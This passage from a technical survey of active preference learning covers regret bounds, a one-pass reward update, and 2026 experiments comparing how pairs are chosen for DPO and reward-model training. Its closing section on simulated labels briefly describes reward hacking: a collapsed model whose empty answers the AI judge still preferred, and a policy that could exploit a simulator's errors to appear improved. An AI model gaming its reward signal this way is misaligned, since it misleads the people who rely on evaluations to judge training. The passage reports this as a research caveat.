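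| SE-POPO | Unpenalized reward lost by the final policy | ε after dR_max⁷/ε² labels |
| DEPO | Total win rate lost against a sampler that changes | e^(O(S)) · d√T |
| Greedy sampling | Total penalized reward lost, with rewards between 0 and 1 | ηe^(2η) |

A small loss in penalized reward implies a small loss in actual reward only if the penalty is weak. If the reference model gives the best answer with probability p, the penalty can lower the actual reward by up to log(1/p)/η. For an answer that appears once in a million attempts, keeping this loss below 0.1 requires η to be at least 138, which makes e^(2η) about 10¹²⁰. XPO's bound has no such factor, so XPO can use a very weak penalty and still guarantee a high actual reward.

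The regret of greedy sampling also doesn't count the reference model's answer, even though people see it in every round. The definition for dueling bandits averages the losses of both answers, so regret under that definition would grow in proportion to T unless the reference model were already nearly optimal. The log T rate is therefore relevant when only the trained policy's answers matter, not when users must read both.

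Assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 also removes saturation, because every gap is then at most 1 and every slope is at least 0.197. With a wider range, the limit on likelihood ratios becomes e^(ηR_max), and comparisons with a poor reference model can be as uninformative as in the example with gaps of 8 and 10.

### Updating the reward without revisiting old comparisons

All these algorithms refit on every past comparison after each new label. After a million labels, even one pass over the data per refit would add up to about 500 billion evaluations. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, avoid this for linear rewards with an update that uses each comparison once:

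θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − s · Mₜ⁻¹(σ(zₜᵀθₜ) − yₜ)zₜ.

If θₜ₊₁ lies outside the allowed set, the learner then moves it to the nearest allowed weights, measuring distance in the norm weighted by Mₜ. The vector after Mₜ⁻¹ is the gradient of the loss on the new comparison, and s sets the step size. Mₜ is a running information matrix plus s times the new comparison's contribution. Because Mₜ summarizes past comparisons, the learner takes small steps in directions they have tested often and larger steps elsewhere. After the update, the learner adds zₜzₜᵀ, multiplied by the slope at the new weights, to the running matrix.

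This method is a form of online mirror descent, which replaces the loss on past data with a simple curved approximation. Its storage doesn't grow with the number of comparisons. Its total time is proportional to T, while refitting after every label takes time of order T² log T.

The one-pass estimate also has a better error bound than the older analysis gave for maximum likelihood. The bound is of order √d in the norm weighted by the information matrix, and therefore √(κd) in the norm weighted by V, instead of κ√d. Combining the estimate with MaxInP's rule for choosing pairs gives regret of order d√(κT), an improvement by a factor of √κ. GINOP and SI-CDB remove κ from the leading term, but they aren't one-pass methods.

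The theorem requires strong regularization. With 10 features, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the running matrix starts at about 3,070 times the identity. Each comparison adds at most 1 to the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, so it takes at least 30,000 comparisons for the data to outweigh the starting value in every direction.

Li and colleagues tested the update on a reward model with 4,096 features from Llama 3 8B. A full information matrix would have nearly 17 million entries, so they approximated its effect without storing it. Selecting and learning from 6,400 comparisons took 1,489 seconds, compared with 4,982 seconds for a version that refitted by maximum likelihood. The two reward models had similar accuracy, at 70.4% and 69.8%.

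The guarantee assumes that the features stay fixed. If training also changes the network that produces them, the running matrix still reflects the old features for past comparisons, and rebuilding it requires the old data. The method therefore suits a reward model on top of a frozen network better than it suits DPO or XPO, which update the whole language model.

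## What experiments with language models found

Most algorithms with strong guarantees are too slow for a language model, so experimenters test simpler rules for choosing pairs. Three studies from 2026, all using AI models as labellers, reached different conclusions. A Google DeepMind method that updated the model frequently and chose uncertain pairs needed only a tenth of the usual number of labels. A second study found no consistent advantage over random pairs. A third found that rules from the dueling-bandit literature did worse than random pairs, while rules that favour pairs with large differences in quality did much better.

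### A tenfold saving with frequent updates

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They simulated the labellers with a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. This simulator scored both answers, converted the difference in scores into a winning probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the winner at random according to that probability. The win rate was the average probability that the same simulator would prefer the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

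| Method | Source of the answers | Pair sent for labelling | When the language model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random answers | After all the labels |
| Periodic | Most recent model | Two random answers | After every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current model | Two random answers out of 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current model | The pair out of 16 with the most uncertain winning probability | After every 64 labels |

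The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Online updating and the choice of pairs both contribute to this tenfold saving. The online method, which updates just as often but picks its pairs at random, had win rates well above those of offline training, and the information-directed method's were higher still. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves but give no separate figure for either gain.

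The online gain also depended on adding a small positive constant to the training signal. Without the constant, the signal for each answer was its predicted probability of beating the other answer, minus 1/2. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got rapidly worse, and the constant prevented this decline without a lower learning rate. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online method.

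To measure uncertainty, they attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with its own estimate of the rewards. The method labels the pair for which the networks' predicted winning probabilities vary most. If the networks disagree only slightly, this variance is about

σ′² × (variance of the estimated gap).

The information-directed rule multiplies the variance of the gap by σ′², while the greedy D-optimal rule multiplies it by σ′, so the information-directed rule avoids saturated pairs even more strongly. Under the information-directed rule, a pair with a gap of 5 needs about 1,400 times as much variance in its estimated gap to be chosen over a near-tie, compared with 38 times under the D-optimal rule. The information-directed rule also avoids pairs of responses that mean the same thing. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was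 "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The idea of using such networks came from an earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than less careful exploration, but it improved only the reward model and kept the language model fixed.

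### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion labels offline. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for that method. Setting two such curves equal shows that the gain grows as a power of n, and the power is the ratio of the two values of b minus 1. A rise from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million requires a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.5, the gain at a million labels would be about 70.

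The projection therefore depends heavily on two fitted exponents. A million labels is five times the number of training prompts, and a billion is 5,000 times the largest offline run. The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually approach a 100% win rate. If the information-directed method levelled off below that, the gain would be smaller.

### No consistent advantage over random pairs

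*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a selection rule for online DPO on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), which had reported average gains of 1% to 6% in win rate for models of about a billion parameters. The rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's answers are least predictable. From the answers to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest gap in the reward that the policy implies.

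The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were three open reward models of varying quality and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model, each averaged over three runs, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. For example, the model Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate on harmlessness of 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones. In this setting, however, accuracy on standard benchmarks rose more for the three models trained on selected pairs (0.7 to 1.2 points) than for those trained on random ones (0.1 to 0.5 points).

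One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model also took 181 seconds, about 20 times the 9 seconds for random pairs. Oh and colleagues argue that the extra time is hard to justify even for a small improvement. If experts needed hours to label a batch, three more minutes of computing would hardly matter, but the selection rule would still have to reduce the number of labels needed.

The main exception was Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With random pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With selected pairs, it changed by less than half a point under either judge. The results for random pairs varied widely between runs, which suggests that one or two runs out of three collapsed while the rest were fine. In one collapse, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, yet the judge preferred the empty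 answers more than 70% of the time.

Selection didn't reliably prevent collapses. On general instructions with one of the same judges, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Under another judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method. With only three runs per combination, a single collapse can produce differences of this size, so the evidence that selection makes training more stable is weak.

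### What the largest-gap rule tests

The rule's second step uses only the size of the estimated gap, not the uncertainty about it, although Oh and colleagues call the rule uncertainty-based. In the Bradley-Terry information formula, a larger gap means a smaller slope, so among pairs with equally long difference vectors, the rule picks the one with the least information. Shen and colleagues classify it as a maximum-difference rule, the opposite of entropy sampling.

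The negative result is therefore weak evidence against the rules recommended in theoretical work, which combine the slope with uncertainty about the gap. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule. Shen and colleagues tested the recommended kind of rule for reward models, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Of eight selection rules, two versions of D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results.

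The name "preference certainty" has been used for two opposite rules. Muldrew and colleagues use it for the size of the implied gap and pick the pairs where the gap is largest. *CoAct* (2026) includes a baseline with the same name, credited to the same paper, that picks the pairs where the gap is smallest, so a result for one version doesn't carry over to the other.

Muldrew and colleagues had a reason to prefer large gaps. DPO makes its largest corrections when the model is confidently wrong, and they expected such errors to be common early in training. A short calculation shows how common they must be. Let u be the true gap between two answers and û the gap that the policy implies. Each label pushes the policy towards the winner, with a weight equal to the probability it had given to the other answer winning. Averaged over the two possible labels, the net push towards the first answer is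 proportional to

σ(u)(1 − σ(û)) − (1 − σ(u))σ(û) = σ(u) − σ(û).

If the policy implies a gap of 3, the net push has size 0.91 when the true gap is −3 and zero when the true gap is 3. If the policy implies no gap and the true gap is 3 in either direction, the net push has size 0.45. So if the answers otherwise differ by similar amounts, large implied gaps give larger corrections on average only when the policy gets the direction wrong more than half the time. At the start, the policy is the reference model and every implied gap is zero, so the rule can't distinguish between pairs.

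### Looking for large differences in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for selecting which two answers to label, using about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each prompt, 30 language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters each wrote an answer. A reward model with 20 small networks predicted the quality of each answer and estimated how uncertain that prediction was, and a selection rule picked two answers. A large Qwen model then scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won. The reward model was updated with the new labels after every 64 prompts.

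They used DPO to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on each finished dataset and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. Separately, they trained a new reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

| Rule | Pair chosen | Difference in judge's score | Gain after DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
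| Random | Any two answers | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | Widest confidence interval for the winning probability | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Best answers under two random draws | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A likely best answer and its strongest rival | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | Best answer under one draw, worst under another | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible winning probability | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
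| MaxMin | Best and worst after scoring all 30 answers | 3.3 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB are new rules for choosing pairs with large differences. Both improved the DPO model far more than random selection did, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs improved it more than 60,000 random pairs did. Much of this gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS still raised scores by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random pairs.

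The advantage for reward models is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, reward models gained an average of 27.7 points with DRTS and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 with random pairs in the main experiment. The main results used settings tuned separately for DPO and for reward models, which may explain part of the difference. The gains after DPO also fell in the repeats, to 11.4 and 10.1 points, but were still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

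Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers, as intended, and both answers in a typical pair scored above 4.5 out of 5. These pairs produced worse reward models than random pairs did, although the theory of dueling bandits favours them because their slopes are steep. One likely reason is that a learner that compares only excellent answers sees few of the differences between good and bad ones, which RewardBench 2 also tests. The answer with the higher score also always won, so the labels contained no Bradley-Terry noise and a steep slope brought none of its usual benefit.

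The results for DPO held on three other collections of prompts, the largest with 272,000. They depended on having weak models in the pool. DRTS did much worse when only the 15 largest models supplied answers, but it did about as well with the five largest and five smallest as with all 30.

### Good for estimation or good for training

The formula for the average push explains why pairs with a large true gap can be good training examples even though they contain little information. At the start of DPO every implied gap is zero, so the average push for a true gap of u is σ(u) − 1/2. This is 0.05 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.49 for a gap of 5. The label for a pair with a gap of 5 gives little information about the size of the gap, but it nearly always pushes the policy in the right direction.

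*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) distinguishes methods that select feedback to train a policy from those that select it to estimate a preference model. Most of the theory is about estimating preferences or finding the best option, and assumes that the learner can then act on what it has learned. DPO, however, trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found that the larger the gap between two answers' scores, the better the model DPO produced. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the size of this gap and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Their explanation is that when two answers are nearly alike, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that large-gap pairs speed up convergence if the policy already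 ranks them correctly.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), DPO usually worked best when the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the average reward and the rejected answer was two below. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, which gives the largest gap, worked less well. The best choice of pairs also depends on the training method. Pang and colleagues found that close pairs helped when the model was trained only to imitate the preferred answer. Melikidze and colleagues found that random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, provided there were many pairs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) likewise criticizes earlier selection methods for judging the quality of data without considering the model or the training objective.

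This distinction helps to reconcile the three studies. InfoMax and Google DeepMind's information-directed rule both choose the pair whose winning probability is most uncertain. InfoMax was among the worst rules for DPO, although it produced a slightly better reward model than random pairs did. In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, the labels trained a reward model, and for each labelled pair the policy also learned from three unlabelled pairs that combined answers with high and low estimated rewards. Google DeepMind's method could therefore label pairs that were useful for estimating rewards and still train the policy mostly on pairs with large gaps in estimated reward.

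The two rules also differ in how they measure uncertainty. InfoMax adds the uncertainties of the two answers, while Google DeepMind's rule compares each network's predictions for the pair, so an error that affects both answers equally cancels out. The source of the answers also matters. With 30 models to choose from, InfoMax often picked small, erratic ones. All 16 candidates in the Gemma experiment came from the current policy, so labels were less likely to go to answers the policy would never give.

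Looking for large gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues. The rules they tested measured different gaps. DRTS and DeltaUCB used a separate reward model, and the judge's scores confirm that the selected answers differed in quality. Muldrew and colleagues' rule uses the gap implied by the policy. *Less is More* (2025) found almost no correlation between implied gaps and those from an external reward model on four datasets, so a pair with a large implied gap may contain two equally good answers. If the implied gap is right, the policy has already learned the preference and the average push is close to zero.

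These explanations fit the results, but the studies also differ in model size, training method and the number of updates. A direct test would keep these fixed and vary only the selection rule and whether a separate reward model chooses the training pairs.

### What simulated labels leave untested

The Gemma experiment was unusually favourable to the Bradley-Terry model, because the simulator drew every label from it. The simulated labellers had no cyclic preferences and never overlooked a difference. Overlooked differences could be a particular problem for a rule that selects uncertain pairs, because it may use many labels on subtle errors that people miss.

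A single simulator also represents only one set of preferences. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained a model with DPO on conflicting preferences. During training, the model increasingly favoured the majority's preferred answers, while its rewards for minority preferences moved further in the wrong direction. None of the three 2026 studies tests whether active selection would make this better or worse.

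Using the same judge for training and evaluation can also hide errors. Gemma-2B's empty answers scored well because the judge preferred them, and only the separate benchmarks revealed the collapse. In the Google DeepMind study, the simulator supplied both the labels and the win rates, so a model that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would appear to improve. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. If it disagreed with people mostly on close pairs, human labels would be least reliable for the pairs that double Thompson sampling selects, and the advantage of large gaps in DPO might be even greater.

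AI judges can also be more consistent than people. Muldrew and colleagues chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 partly because GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when asked twice, while GPT-3.5 did so about 60% of the time. Human labellers would probably make more random errors on difficult pairs, and selection rules differ in how many difficult pairs they choose.

All three studies treat every label as requiring the same effort. People may need much longer to compare two long answers with a subtle difference than to reject an obviously bad one, so a rule that reduces the number of labels may reduce working time by less. Frequent updates also add waiting time, because each round must finish before the next can use its results. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds. A simulator labels each batch almost at once, but if a team of people needed an hour per batch,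 the experiment would take about 310 working hours, or nearly eight weeks at 40 hours a week.
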